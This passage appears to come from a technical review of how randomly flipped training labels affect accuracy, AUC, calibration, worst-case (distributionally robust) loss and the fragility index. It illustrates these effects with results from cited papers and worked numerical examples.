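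| Labels flipped | Accuracy, language model | Accuracy, simple classifier | Language model's average confidence minus its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.9 | 85.9 | +6.6 |
| 10% | 86.7 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 79.1 | −12.3 |
| 40% | 78.1 | 66.4 | −24.3 |

The two models are almost equally accurate on clean labels, but the language model is nearly 12 points ahead when 40% of the labels are wrong, so a test on clean data alone would have given little reason to prefer it.

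The last column shows a loss of confidence that accuracy doesn't measure. At a flip rate of 40%, the language model is right 78% of the time, but its average confidence is only about 54%. If a company let the model act alone only when it was at least 80% confident, many more messages would go to staff, even though most of the model's answers were still right. Flips pull class probabilities towards the middle, so some loss of confidence is inevitable. In this experiment, part of the loss may also come from the last step of training, which adjusted the model's confidence using a sample that contained flipped labels.

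Khan and Misri also report the expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The error was 7.0% on clean labels, where the model was overconfident, and 6.4% at a flip rate of 10%, where it was underconfident by about the same amount. It then rose to 24.4% at a flip rate of 40%.

The model was run only once at each flip rate. Two runs on clean labels disagreed on 9.5% of the test messages, and the run with 10% flips disagreed with a clean-label run on 8.1%, so its 0.2-point loss is indistinguishable from chance.

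*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers three older language models that sort reviews into positive and negative. At a flip rate of 40%, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2, from 94.4% to 57.7% for a small version of Qwen2, and from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama-2. Qwen2 scored 70.0% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on these flipped labels made it less accurate. Llama-2 scored 95.1% at a flip rate of 30%, above its result with clean labels, which suggests results vary by several points from run to run.

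Neither paper reports AUC. The Khan and Misri model returns a probability for every option, so calculating one-versus-rest AUC would have taken little extra work.

### Medical images, where only AUC is reported

Studies of medical images, by contrast, often report AUC but not accuracy. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find abnormalities in CT scans. Its AUC, averaged over the abnormalities, was 0.856 on clean labels, 0.795 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.529 at 40%, which is barely better than guessing. That is a far larger drop than for any model in the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. Many such abnormalities are rare, which may partly explain the drop, because random flips do the most damage to the ranking of rare positives.

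Li and colleagues also tested flip rates above 50%. Flipping 80% of the labels is equivalent to flipping 20% and swapping the class names, so the AUC should be 0.205, one minus the AUC at 20%. They measured 0.201. By the same reasoning, flipping every label should give an AUC of 0.144, and they measured 0.135.

AUC can also stay high under heavy label noise. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a model trained on 50,000 tissue images with 27.2% of the labels flipped at random reached an AUC between 0.938 and 0.958.

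*Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* reports an older tuberculosis test, with only 800 chest X-rays, in which AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.809 at a flip rate of 30%. The paper's figures also imply an AUC of about 0.775 at a flip rate of 50%, where it should average 0.5. Clean validation labels decided which version of the model to keep, which probably let some true label information back in. The same leak probably made the drop at 30% smaller, so that result is hard to trust.

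AUC sometimes falls less than other measures. *A new hybrid model for improving outlier detection* describes a test in which only anomalies were mislabelled. When 10% of them were labelled normal, precision fell from 0.688 to 0.589 and AUC from 0.887 to 0.866. Flipping labels in only one direction throws off a fixed threshold but does not change the best ranking.

### Correcting suspected errors

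Another way to measure the effect of wrong labels is to correct them and see whether the model improves. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, did this with 870,514 apps, labelled by whether they later disappeared from Google's app store. The label is meant to show which apps broke the store's rules, but it is sometimes wrong because some developers withdraw their own apps and some spam apps stay up for a long time.

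The researchers used three programs to look for suspicious labels, and 7,598 apps were flagged by all three. Flipping the labels of the suspected apps in the training data lowered the AUC from 0.7941 to 0.7935. With more aggressive settings, the AUC rose by 0.0001 or fell by 0.0055. The researchers ran no significance tests, but on a test set of 261,155 apps the AUC has a standard error of about 0.0009, so the first two changes are well within chance variation.

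An effect this small is not surprising, because the 7,598 apps are less than 1% of the data. In the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, randomly flipping even 10–20% of the labels lowered CatBoost's AUC by only 2 points. The test labels also contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a model that learned the true labels would be scored as wrong wherever a test label was wrong.

It is also uncertain how many of the 7,598 labels were wrong. A model trained only on these apps, or as many of them as were available for training, had an AUC of 0.25, so it ranked apps mostly backwards. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic label errors, though not as proof that every label is wrong. But the programs picked these apps largely because their labels contradicted the usual pattern, so a model trained on them would rank apps backwards even if all the labels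 were right.

One of the three programs flagged 185,451 training apps as suspicious, nearly a third of the total. When the researchers deleted these apps instead of relabelling them, AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.768, meaning the model had become worse at telling the two groups apart, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose slightly from 0.733 to 0.738. The new model caught more of the removed apps (75.0%, up from 70.4%) but also raised more false alarms.

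## Worst-case loss and sensitivity to shifted data

Accuracy and AUC describe a model on one test set, but the model may face a different mix of cases in use. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model, for example, may have older patients than the hospital that supplied the data. A worst-case measure gives the highest expected loss a model could have if the data shifted by a limited amount. The worst case is over the mix of data, not over which labels flip. Unlike accuracy and AUC, this measure depends on how confident the model's mistakes are, which makes it very sensitive to flipped labels.

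### From the average loss to the worst one

Let P be the observed distribution, which gives each of n cases a probability of 1/n, and let ℓ be the loss on a case. The average loss is the expected loss under P, written E_P[ℓ]. The worst-case loss is

the maximum of E_Q[ℓ] over all distributions Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r,

where D measures how far apart two distributions are and the radius r limits the shift. When r is zero, the worst-case loss is the average loss. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize the worst-case loss instead of the average.

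One common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each case:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The KL divergence of Q from P is zero when the two distributions are identical. If ten cases each have a probability of 0.1 under P, doubling one to 0.2 and shrinking the others equally gives a divergence of 0.044. The divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to a case that has zero probability under P, so a Q with finite divergence can only reweight the cases already in the data.

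The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability around, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance:

W(Q, P) = the minimum over π of Σ π(x, y) · ‖x − y‖.

Here π(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from x to y. Raising one of ten patients' blood pressure from 120 to 130 moves a probability of 0.1 by 10 units, which gives a distance of 0.1 × 10 = 1. With this distance, the shifted data can include cases that nobody has observed, provided they are close to observed ones.

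### How the worst case reweights the data

For KL divergence, the worst distribution has a simple formula. It is easiest to derive by charging a price k for each unit of divergence instead of fixing a radius. The worst Q then maximizes

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − k Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

with the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each qᵢ to zero gives ℓᵢ − k(ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0, where the constant μ keeps the total at 1. Solving for qᵢ shows that it is proportional to pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/k). A lower price k corresponds to a larger radius.

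Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.1 on each of nine cases and a loss of 3 on a tenth, whose label was flipped. The average loss is 0.39. At k = 1, each case has a weight of e raised to its loss, so the nine cases have a combined weight of 9 × e^0.1 = 9.9 and the flipped case has a weight of e³ = 20.1, or 67% of the total.

| Price k | Weight on the flipped case | Expected loss | KL divergence from the observed data |
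|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 10% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 32% | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.04 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 2.92 | 2.12 |

With the logistic loss, each case's weight at k = 1 is inversely proportional to the probability the classifier gave its label. The classifier gave the flipped label a probability of 0.05 and the other labels about 0.90, so the flipped case counts about 18 times as much as any other.

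A model that gives every case a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on each one, so its worst-case loss is also 0.69. The first classifier has a lower average loss, but its worst-case loss is higher once the radius exceeds about 0.05. However, the tenth case is mislabeled, and the first classifier predicts all ten correctly. With the correct label, its loss on that case would be 0.05 and its worst-case loss could never exceed 0.1. Worst-case loss is therefore a fair measure in a flipping test only if the test labels are clean.

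### Training on the worst case

Worst-case training has a bigger problem, because a flipping test deliberately makes some training labels wrong. As a model learns the true pattern, its losses on the flipped labels rise, and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives those labels more weight.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small neural network with ordinary training and with each of two kinds of DRO. One minimizes the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the share of cases with the highest losses. The other uses the chi-square divergence, which is based on squared differences. On the original 5,049 training cases, both kinds of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training even though the losses they were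 minimizing fell steadily.

They then removed 1,000 training cases in five rounds, dropping the 200 with the highest loss under ordinary training each time. DRO became stable and accurate on the remaining 4,049. When they flipped 20% of those labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both kinds of DRO became much less accurate and unstable again. The removal step favours DRO because it deletes the cases that cause it problems, but the flips isolate the effect of wrong labels. CVaR is especially sensitive to wrong labels because, if 20% of them are wrong and the model is good, the 10% of cases with the highest loss will be almost entirely mislabelled.

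### When reweighting gives back the ordinary classifier

With enough data and a flexible enough model, however, worst-case training can end up with the same classifier as ordinary training. For KL divergence, the worst-case objective at price k is k ln E_P[exp(ℓ/k)]. A fully flexible model can choose a separate score for each kind of case. If a share η′ of the labels for one kind of case are positive, the score s that minimizes this objective satisfies

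s/(1 − s) = (η′/(1 − η′))^(k/(k+1)).

At η′ = 0.9 and k = 1, ordinary training gives a score of 0.90 and worst-case training gives 0.75. Worst-case training moves scores towards one half but never past it, and doesn't change their order, so accuracy and AUC stay the same.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a more general version for accuracy. Their result covers common losses, such as the logistic loss, and a family of divergences that includes KL. It assumes that the model can represent any function and that the true distribution is known. Zhai and colleagues were far from those conditions, with about 4,000 cases.

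Hu and colleagues also proved that when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate. The worst-case distribution can raise the error rate only by moving weight from correct cases to mistakes, so the result depends only on how many mistakes there are. With a KL radius of 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes about 50% and one of 13% becomes about 55%. Classifiers with different error rates tie only if their worst-case rates both reach 100%. The worst-case error rate therefore adds nothing to accuracy for ranking models.

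For limited data and models, they showed that worst-case training produces a classifier that also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more. That makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its error rate robust to shifts. In their experiments with linear models on eight datasets, reweighting individual cases gave a higher ordinary error rate than normal training on every dataset. On satellite images, for example, the error rate rose from 25.2% to 30.8%.

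Hu and colleagues traced the problem to the freedom to reweight every case separately. They have the user sort the training cases into groups, such as classes or places of collection, and allow shifts only in the sizes of the groups. With KL divergence, each group's weight depends on the exponential of its average loss. On a dataset about adult incomes, the worst-case error under shifts in class sizes fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

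Grouping should also help with random flips, because the flips give every large group roughly the same share of wrong labels. This does not hold when the groups are the labelled classes and one class is rare. In the earlier example with 5% positives and a flip rate of 0.1, 68% of the cases labelled positive were really negative, so extra weight on that group would mostly go to wrong labels.

Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst group, didn't do well in the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. At flip rates of 10–20%, it lost 1.51 points of accuracy and 2.35 points of AUC. At 30–40%, it lost 3.71 points of accuracy and 7.87 points of AUC, the largest AUC loss of the eight models. Concentrating on one group leaves fewer examples to average out the flips, which may explain part of the loss. But the published averages don't include an ordinary neural network on the nine datasets where Group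 DRO could be trained, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss came from the worst-case objective.

### Telling wrong labels from hard cases

A high loss can mean that a label is wrong or that a case belongs to a rare group the model handles badly. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is meant to help with the rare group, but the loss alone can't separate the two.

DORO, the method Zhai and colleagues propose, sorts each batch of training cases by loss, discards a fixed share with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In the ten-case example, discarding a tenth removes the case with the flipped label, and the worst-case loss drops to 0.1. The discarded share should be at least as large as the share of wrong labels, which is known in a flipping test but usually not in practice. If the discarded share is too large, the method also removes correctly labelled cases from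 the rare groups that DRO was meant to protect.

Other methods reverse the reweighting, so that cases with high losses count for less. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) minimizes the loss over nearby distributions instead of maximizing it. With KL divergence, the weight becomes proportional to exp(−ℓ/k), and at k = 1 the flipped case's share of the weight falls from 10% to 0.6%. *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (2024) also chooses weights for the training cases that lower the loss. Both methods help when high losses mostly come from wrong labels, but they remove the protection against shifts towards cases that are hard but correctly labelled.

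Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that errors in the training data and shifts at test time need separate defences. For shifts, they use the Wasserstein distance, which turns worst-case training for many linear models into ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. This avoids the exponential weights that concentrate on flipped labels. For training errors, their algorithm estimates averages in a way that a minority of bad examples can't distort much. If an adversary corrupts a share ε of the examples, the error in the worst-case objective is at most proportional to √ε, so four times as much corruption doubles the bound. The guarantee covers convex losses on linear models, not neural networks.

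DRO can also allow for doubt about the labels themselves. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, Yi and Wang, 2024) starts from an estimate of the true label's probability, given the case and the annotators' labels, and minimizes the worst-case loss over nearby estimates. With the simplest loss the method allows, and a radius that lets a probability of 0.1 move between labels, it assigns a label only if that label's estimated probability is at least 0.6. Below that, the best score is one half. The algorithm uses a similar rule to leave uncertain cases out of the training labels.

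### Worst-case sensitivity

Worst-case loss depends on the radius, and there is rarely an obvious value to choose. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, measure instead how fast the worst-case loss starts to rise as the radius grows from zero. They define worst-case sensitivity as

S = the limit, as r goes to 0, of (worst-case loss at radius r − average loss) / g(r),

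where g(r) is √r for KL and similar smooth divergences, and r for the other distances they consider. For all of these except Wasserstein, the sensitivity is a measure of how spread out the losses are. The table gives the value for the ten-case example. Each distance has its own units, so the rows aren't comparable with each other.

| Shifts allowed | What the sensitivity equals | Ten-case example |
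|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Standard deviation of the loss, times √2 | 1.23 |
| Total variation (the sum of all changes in probability) | Half the range from lowest to highest loss | 1.45 |
| A cap on how much any case's weight can grow | Average loss minus the lowest loss | 0.29 |
| A mixture of the observed data and its worst-off tenth | Average loss of the worst-off tenth minus the overall average | 2.61 |
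| Wasserstein distance | Steepest rise in loss per unit of distance moved | Depends on the features |

With the tenth label corrected, all four numbers would be below 0.05, so nearly all of the measured sensitivity comes from one wrong label.

For small shifts, the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus g(r) × S. At the first KL shift in the earlier table, this approximation gives 0.57, and the exact value is 0.58. Minimizing the worst-case loss is therefore nearly the same as minimizing a weighted sum of the average loss and the sensitivity. Gotoh and colleagues recommend training at several radii, plotting average loss against sensitivity, and choosing a point on the curve.

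Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between profit and sensitivity with a shop that must decide how much stock to order. Maximizing average profit gives an expected profit of 13.2 and a sensitivity of 211. With a chi-square radius of 0.114, sensitivity falls by a tenth, to 190, but profit falls by over a fifth, to 10.3. The ordinary solution orders 24 units, while the robust one orders 44 with a chi-square radius of 1.7 but only 18 with a cap on the weights, so calling a solution "robust" means little without naming the distance. They also warn that optimistic methods, which minimize over nearby distributions, raise the sensitivity.

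### Robust satisficing

Another way to avoid choosing a radius is to choose a target loss. Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues introduced in 2023, fixes a target τ and looks for the model with the smallest k such that

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ + k · D(Q, P) for every distribution Q.

DRO limits the shift and minimizes the worst-case loss within that limit. Robust satisficing allows any shift and minimizes k, the rate at which the loss can exceed a target as the shift grows. The fragility index applies the robust satisficing idea to ranking. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) sets the target a chosen percentage above the lowest achievable average loss. It shows that if the loss can't rise faster than a slope L as the data move, k never exceeds L. In its experiments, robust satisficing was less sensitive to the choice of target than DRO was to the choice of shift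 limit.

The choice of target τ changes which of the two models from the earlier example looks more robust. With KL divergence, the condition is equivalent to k ln E_P[exp(ℓ/k)] ≤ τ. For a target of 0.5, the classifier with one flipped label needs a k of about 4.1, and the model that always answers 0.5 can't meet the target because its loss is 0.69. For a looser target of 0.7, the classifier needs a k of 1.8 and the uninformed model needs zero, so the uninformed model looks more robust.

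Flipped labels also limit which loss targets a model can reach. At a flip rate of 0.1, even a model that identifies every true class correctly has an average logistic loss of at least 0.325 on flipped labels, given enough data. A model could then reach a target of 0.2, which might be easy on clean data, only by memorizing wrong labels.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and robust satisficing when the data shift between training and use. For ordinary training, their upper bound on the extra loss grows with a constant L times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. The bound for DRO counts only the part of the shift beyond its radius, while the bound for robust satisficing keeps the full distance but replaces L with a smaller constant k. Both methods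 have a higher loss than ordinary training when there is no shift. DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, and robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. Random label flips fit neither case well, because they corrupt the training data that both methods start from.

### Worst-case versions of AUC

AUC compares pairs of cases, so a worst-case version needs a rule for how the pairs can shift. *A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model* (Ma and Lejeune, 2020) treats each positive-negative pair as a single data point. It replaces the count of wrongly ordered pairs with the hinge loss, which is zero if the positive case scores at least 1 above the negative one and rises linearly as that lead falls below 1. The model minimizes the expected hinge loss under the worst distribution of pairs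 within a given Wasserstein distance. One version lets only the weights of the observed pairs change, and the other lets the pairs themselves move. With small training sets, the robust models had better worst results on new data than ordinary AUC training and an SVM for most datasets. Those tests concerned uncertain features, not wrong labels.

Flipped labels create pairs that such a method could overweight. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 475 of the 120,400 pairs consist of a true negative labelled positive and a true positive labelled negative. Suppose a good model scores every true positive 0.8 above every true negative. If the worst case reweights pairs by the exponential rule, with the score difference as the loss and k = 0.2, the share of the weight on those 475 pairs rises from 0.4% to 24%.

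Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DRAUC*, shift individual cases instead of pairs and minimize an upper limit on the worst-case ranking loss, which is easier to compute than the loss itself. They found that when one class is rare, a very small average shift is enough to reach this worst case. With one positive scored 0.99 and 99 negatives scored 0.01, moving all the cases to a score of about 0.02 removes the ranking entirely. The average squared distance moved is only about 0.01, because only the positive moves far. With balanced classes, removing the ranking would take an average squared distance of about 0.24. The moved positive looks just like a negative but keeps its positive label, so training on the worst case introduces label noise even when the original labels were correct.

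To fix this, they give the positives and the negatives separate limits, so that a large shift in the rare class no longer looks small in the overall average. They tested both versions on image datasets with rare positives and corrupted test images, so the results measure robustness to damaged features, not to flipped labels.

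## The fragility index and a flipping experiment on heart-disease data

Flipped labels can change how confident a model is in its mistakes without changing its accuracy or AUC. In *Fragility Index* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues proposed the fragility index (FI), which depends on the size of the mistakes and is high when a classifier ranks a negative case far above a positive one. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) extended the index to more than two classes, built training methods around it and tested them with flipped labels. The FI is unrelated to the fragility index used in clinical trials, which counts how many patients' outcomes would have to change for a result to lose statistical significance.

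### From ranking error to the index

The ranking error ε of a pair is the score of the negative case minus the score of the positive case. If a healthy patient scores 0.40 and an ill one 0.30, ε is 0.10 and the pair is in the wrong order. AUC depends on how many pairs have an error above zero, while FI also depends on how large those errors are.

FI applies the robust satisficing condition from the previous section to ranking errors instead of losses. It is the smallest k for which

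E_Q[ε] ≤ τ + k · D(Q, Q̂) for every distribution Q of pairs,

where Q̂ is the observed distribution of positive-negative pairs, D is a distance between distributions and τ is a target. Cui and colleagues usually set τ to zero, the boundary between a right and a wrong order. If FI is 0.2, the average ranking error can exceed the target by at most 0.2 for each unit of shift in the data. Lower is better.

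With KL divergence as the distance, the worst-case formula for losses applies to ranking errors too, and FI is the value of k that solves

k ln E[exp(ε/k)] = τ.

The left side falls steadily as k grows, from the largest ranking error in the data to the average, so a program can find k by repeatedly halving an interval. At τ = 0, the equation holds when the average of exp(ε/k) over all pairs equals 1.

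Since ε is a negative's score minus a positive's score, exp(ε/k) is a product. Its average over all pairs equals the average of exp(score/k) over the negatives times the average of exp(−score/k) over the positives, so the program never has to list the pairs. The product also implies that in the worst shift, negatives with high scores and positives with low scores become more common, while every case keeps its label. FI therefore measures how much the ranking would suffer if the mix of patients became harder, not if some labels were wrong.

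### A four-case example

Cui and colleagues compare two classifiers on four cases. Both have an accuracy and AUC of 0.75, but their fragility indices are 0.073 and 0.163. The scores below reproduce those values. The classifiers differ only in the score they give the lower-scoring positive case.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two positives | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.20 |
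| Scores of the two negatives | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10 |
| Ranking errors of the four pairs | 0.10, −0.20, −0.50, −0.80 | 0.20, −0.10, −0.50, −0.80 |
| k that solves the equation at τ = 0 | 0.0730 | 0.1633 |
| exp(ε/k) for the four pairs | 3.93, 0.06, 0.00, 0.00 | 3.40, 0.54, 0.05, 0.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, each classifier misses the weaker positive and gets the other three cases right. Each also ranks one of the four positive-negative pairs wrongly. In both columns, the four values of exp(ε/k) average 1, apart from rounding.

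The wrongly ordered pair contributes most of the sum. If the other three pairs contributed nothing, k would be that pair's error divided by ln 4, which gives 0.072 for A and 0.144 for B. B's index is higher than 0.144 because its second pair is in the right order by only 0.10, and a small shift in the data would reverse it.

The paper's more realistic example has similar results. A logistic regression and a random forest, each trained on 100 cases, both had an AUC of 0.904, but the logistic regression's FI was 0.211 and the random forest's was 0.125. The logistic regression made more large ranking errors and was more confident when it was wrong. A random forest averages many trees, which tends to keep its scores away from 0 and 1, so part of the difference may come from the scale of the scores.

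### The limit on large errors

FI also limits how many pairs can be badly wrong:

share of pairs with ε ≥ θ is at most exp(−(θ − τ)/FI).

The bound is easy to prove when τ is zero. The average of exp(ε/k) is 1, and its value is at least exp(θ/k) for each pair with an error of at least θ, so the share of such pairs can't exceed exp(−θ/k). With an FI of 0.2, at most about 8% of pairs can have an error of 0.5 or more. For classifier A and θ = 0.10, the limit is 25.4% and the true share is 25%. The guarantee covers only the pairs used to calculate the index, so results from a small test set may not hold for future patients.

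### When the index is zero or infinite

If the average ranking error is above the target, no k satisfies the condition even without a shift, and FI is infinite. The average ranking error is the negatives' average score minus the positives' average score, so a single high-scoring negative can push it above zero even when AUC is good. Suppose every positive scores 0.15, nine negatives score 0.10 and a tenth scores 0.99. AUC is 0.90, but the negatives average 0.189, so FI at τ = 0 is infinite.

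At the other extreme, FI is zero if no ranking error exceeds the target. If a model gives every patient a score of 0.50, all its ranking errors are zero, so its FI at τ = 0 is zero, the best possible value, although its AUC is only 0.5. If the model then scores one healthy patient 0.51, its FI becomes infinite. Anyone using the index should therefore also check the model's AUC.

Weak models can also have a very high FI without making any confident mistakes. When k is large compared with the errors, the equation gives approximately

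FI ≈ variance of ε / (2 × (τ − average ε)).

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average of −0.002, FI is about 2.5, which is 15 times classifier B's. The index is high because the two classes' average scores are nearly equal.

### Buffered AUC

The complaint that AUC ignores the size of errors is older than FI. Norton and Uryasev (2019), in *Maximization of AUC and Buffered AUC in binary classification*, pointed out that measures defined as the probability that an error exceeds a threshold are hard to optimize and hide how large the errors are. To compute their alternative, buffered AUC, they sort the ranking errors from largest to smallest, find the share of pairs with the largest errors whose average error is exactly zero, and subtract that share from one.

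For classifier A, the wrong pair (0.10) and half of the next pair (−0.20) average zero. That is 1.5 pairs out of 4, so buffered AUC is 0.625. For classifier B, reaching an average of zero takes the wrong pair, the next pair and a fifth of the third. That is 2.2 pairs, so buffered AUC is 0.45. Buffered AUC is never higher than AUC, because the share it subtracts always includes the wrong pairs. The program *bAUC_bROC_calculation* can estimate buffered AUC with a running average over the sorted errors or calculate it exactly by linear programming.

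Buffered AUC also separates A from B, and it has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the ranking errors. Halving every error halves FI at τ = 0 but leaves buffered AUC unchanged, because the same pairs still average zero. However, buffered AUC has no counterpart to FI's exponential limit on large errors.

### The heart-disease test

Cui and colleagues ran a label-flipping test on records of 918 patients, 55% of whom had heart disease. After conversion to numbers, each record has 20 features, such as age and blood pressure. In each of 100 trials, they split the patients at random into equal training and test sets and flipped only the training labels.

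They compared ordinary training with two FI-based variants. All three produce linear classifiers with the hinge loss, applied here to single cases instead of pairs. The FI-based variants apply robust satisficing to that loss, one with KL divergence and the other with the Wasserstein distance. Cross-validation chose a target 5, 10 or 15% above the training loss of the ordinary model. The paper also tested XGBoost and six methods meant for noisy labels or better generalization:

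- trimmed loss, which ignores the 10% of cases with the highest losses in each batch
- data purification, which deletes the 10% of training cases with the highest losses and trains again
- generalized cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy, which make the loss less sensitive to labels that contradict the model
- mixup, which Jackson and colleagues also tested
- label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain, with the rest spread over all the classes.

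The FI-based models were about as accurate as ordinarily trained models, with similar AUC and generally lower FI. The Wasserstein variant had the lowest FI throughout. Its AUC also fell less as the flip rate rose and was the best at the higher rates.

At a flip rate of 0.1, the three linear models had similar accuracy and AUC, but ordinary training had the highest FI and the Wasserstein variant the lowest. Cui and colleagues then converted the scores to probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve to them (Platt scaling). Ordinary training still produced more large ranking errors than either variant. The Wasserstein variant was less confident when wrong and more confident when right, so its lower FI on the heart data is probably not due only to the scale of its scores.

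The comparison with the noise-robust methods is less informative, because they ran at fixed settings while cross-validation chose the targets of the FI-based variants. For example, trimming 10% of cases suits a flip rate of 0.1 but is too little at 0.3. On artificial data with 50 training cases, the FI-based models performed about as well as the noise-robust methods, and the Wasserstein variant had a lower FI than most of those methods.

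### How the two variants cope with wrong labels

The KL variant gives more weight to cases with high losses, as does the worst-case training that became unstable when Zhai and colleagues flipped labels. Its mild targets limit this extra weight. If the ordinary model's losses average 0.5 with a variance of 0.6, a target 5% above that average gives a k of about 12. A flipped case with a loss of 3 then counts only about 1.3 times as much as a case with no loss. This small difference explains why the KL variant's results are so close to those of ordinary training.

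The Wasserstein variant uses a distance that includes a penalty for changing a case's label. When that penalty is large enough, training reduces to finding the smallest weights that keep the average training loss within the target. The method then guards only against changes in the features, and it may tolerate flipped labels mainly because small weights make them harder to fit. Small weights also keep the scores close together, which by itself lowers FI.

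The weights can become too small. With 50 artificial training cases and flip rates up to 0.3, the Wasserstein variant usually beat ordinary training, but it did worse at high flip rates when the target was 15% above the ordinary loss. With four classes, it fell behind ordinary training when the flip rate was very high. Cui and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, where the model is too simple to learn the pattern, and suspect that even a target 5% above the ordinary loss was too loose for four classes.

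### On eight datasets, flips made the index look better

The paper also reports results for eight small public datasets, with no flips and with a flip rate of 0.1. The table gives the averages for ordinary training, measured on clean test labels.

| Dataset | Cases | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 10% | AUC, no flips | AUC, 10% | FI, no flips | FI, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (Coimbra) | 116 | 0.695 | 0.635 | 0.789 | 0.717 | 0.154 | 0.115 |
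| Breast cancer (Wisconsin, prognosis) | 198 | 0.756 | 0.750 | 0.645 | 0.611 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Sonar, mines or rocks | 208 | 0.743 | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| Liver disorders | 345 | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.720 | 0.654 | 0.193 | 0.121 |
| Ionosphere radar | 351 | 0.867 | 0.851 | 0.899 | 0.886 | 0.103 | 0.082 |
| Indian liver patients | 583 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.691 | 0.703 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
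| Diabetes | 768 | 0.775 | 0.772 | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.226 | 0.185 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.757 | 0.727 | 0.791 | 0.762 | 0.173 | 0.091 |

After label flips, AUC fell on seven of the eight datasets. FI fell on the same seven, and a lower FI counts as an improvement. On German credit, flipping a tenth of the labels nearly halved FI. Each FI-based variant also had a lower FI after flips on seven datasets. Someone who used FI alone to score a flipping test would conclude that wrong labels made these models more robust.

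A low FI can also come with lower accuracy or AUC. The next table compares the three models at a flip rate of 0.1 on four of the datasets. Each cell gives accuracy, AUC and FI in that order.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | KL variant | Wasserstein variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 0.626, 0.654, 0.121 | 0.624, 0.643, 0.103 | 0.581, 0.576, 0.057 |
| Ionosphere radar | 0.851, 0.886, 0.082 | 0.852, 0.889, 0.080 | 0.788, 0.898, 0.053 |
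| Diabetes | 0.772, 0.827, 0.185 | 0.772, 0.828, 0.170 | 0.725, 0.815, 0.116 |
| German credit | 0.727, 0.762, 0.091 | 0.728, 0.764, 0.095 | 0.708, 0.729, 0.047 |

The Wasserstein variant had the lowest FI on seven of the eight datasets at this flip rate, but it was less accurate than ordinary training on six and had a lower AUC on five. On liver disorders its FI was less than half that of ordinary training, but its ranking was little better than chance. The KL variant had a higher AUC than ordinary training on six datasets, by 0.1 on the Wisconsin data and by 0.004 or less on the other five.

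All three models had an accuracy of 0.712 on the Indian liver data at both flip rates, which suggests that they put nearly every patient in the more common class. The ordinarily trained model had an FI of only 0.013 there, presumably because its scores hardly varied between patients.

### Why FI depends on the scale of the scores

To show how much the scale of the scores affects FI, Cui and colleagues started with a classifier that gave every case its true probability, then moved all its scores part of the way towards 0.5. Moving them halfway left accuracy at 0.860 and AUC at 0.939 but halved FI, from 0.146 to 0.073. The typical error in the probabilities rose from zero to 0.195. At τ = 0, FI always changes in proportion to the spread of the scores.

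Symmetric flips in the training labels also multiply every class probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the FI of a model that learned the flipped probabilities perfectly would therefore fall by 20%. FI fell by 15% to 47% on seven of the eight datasets.

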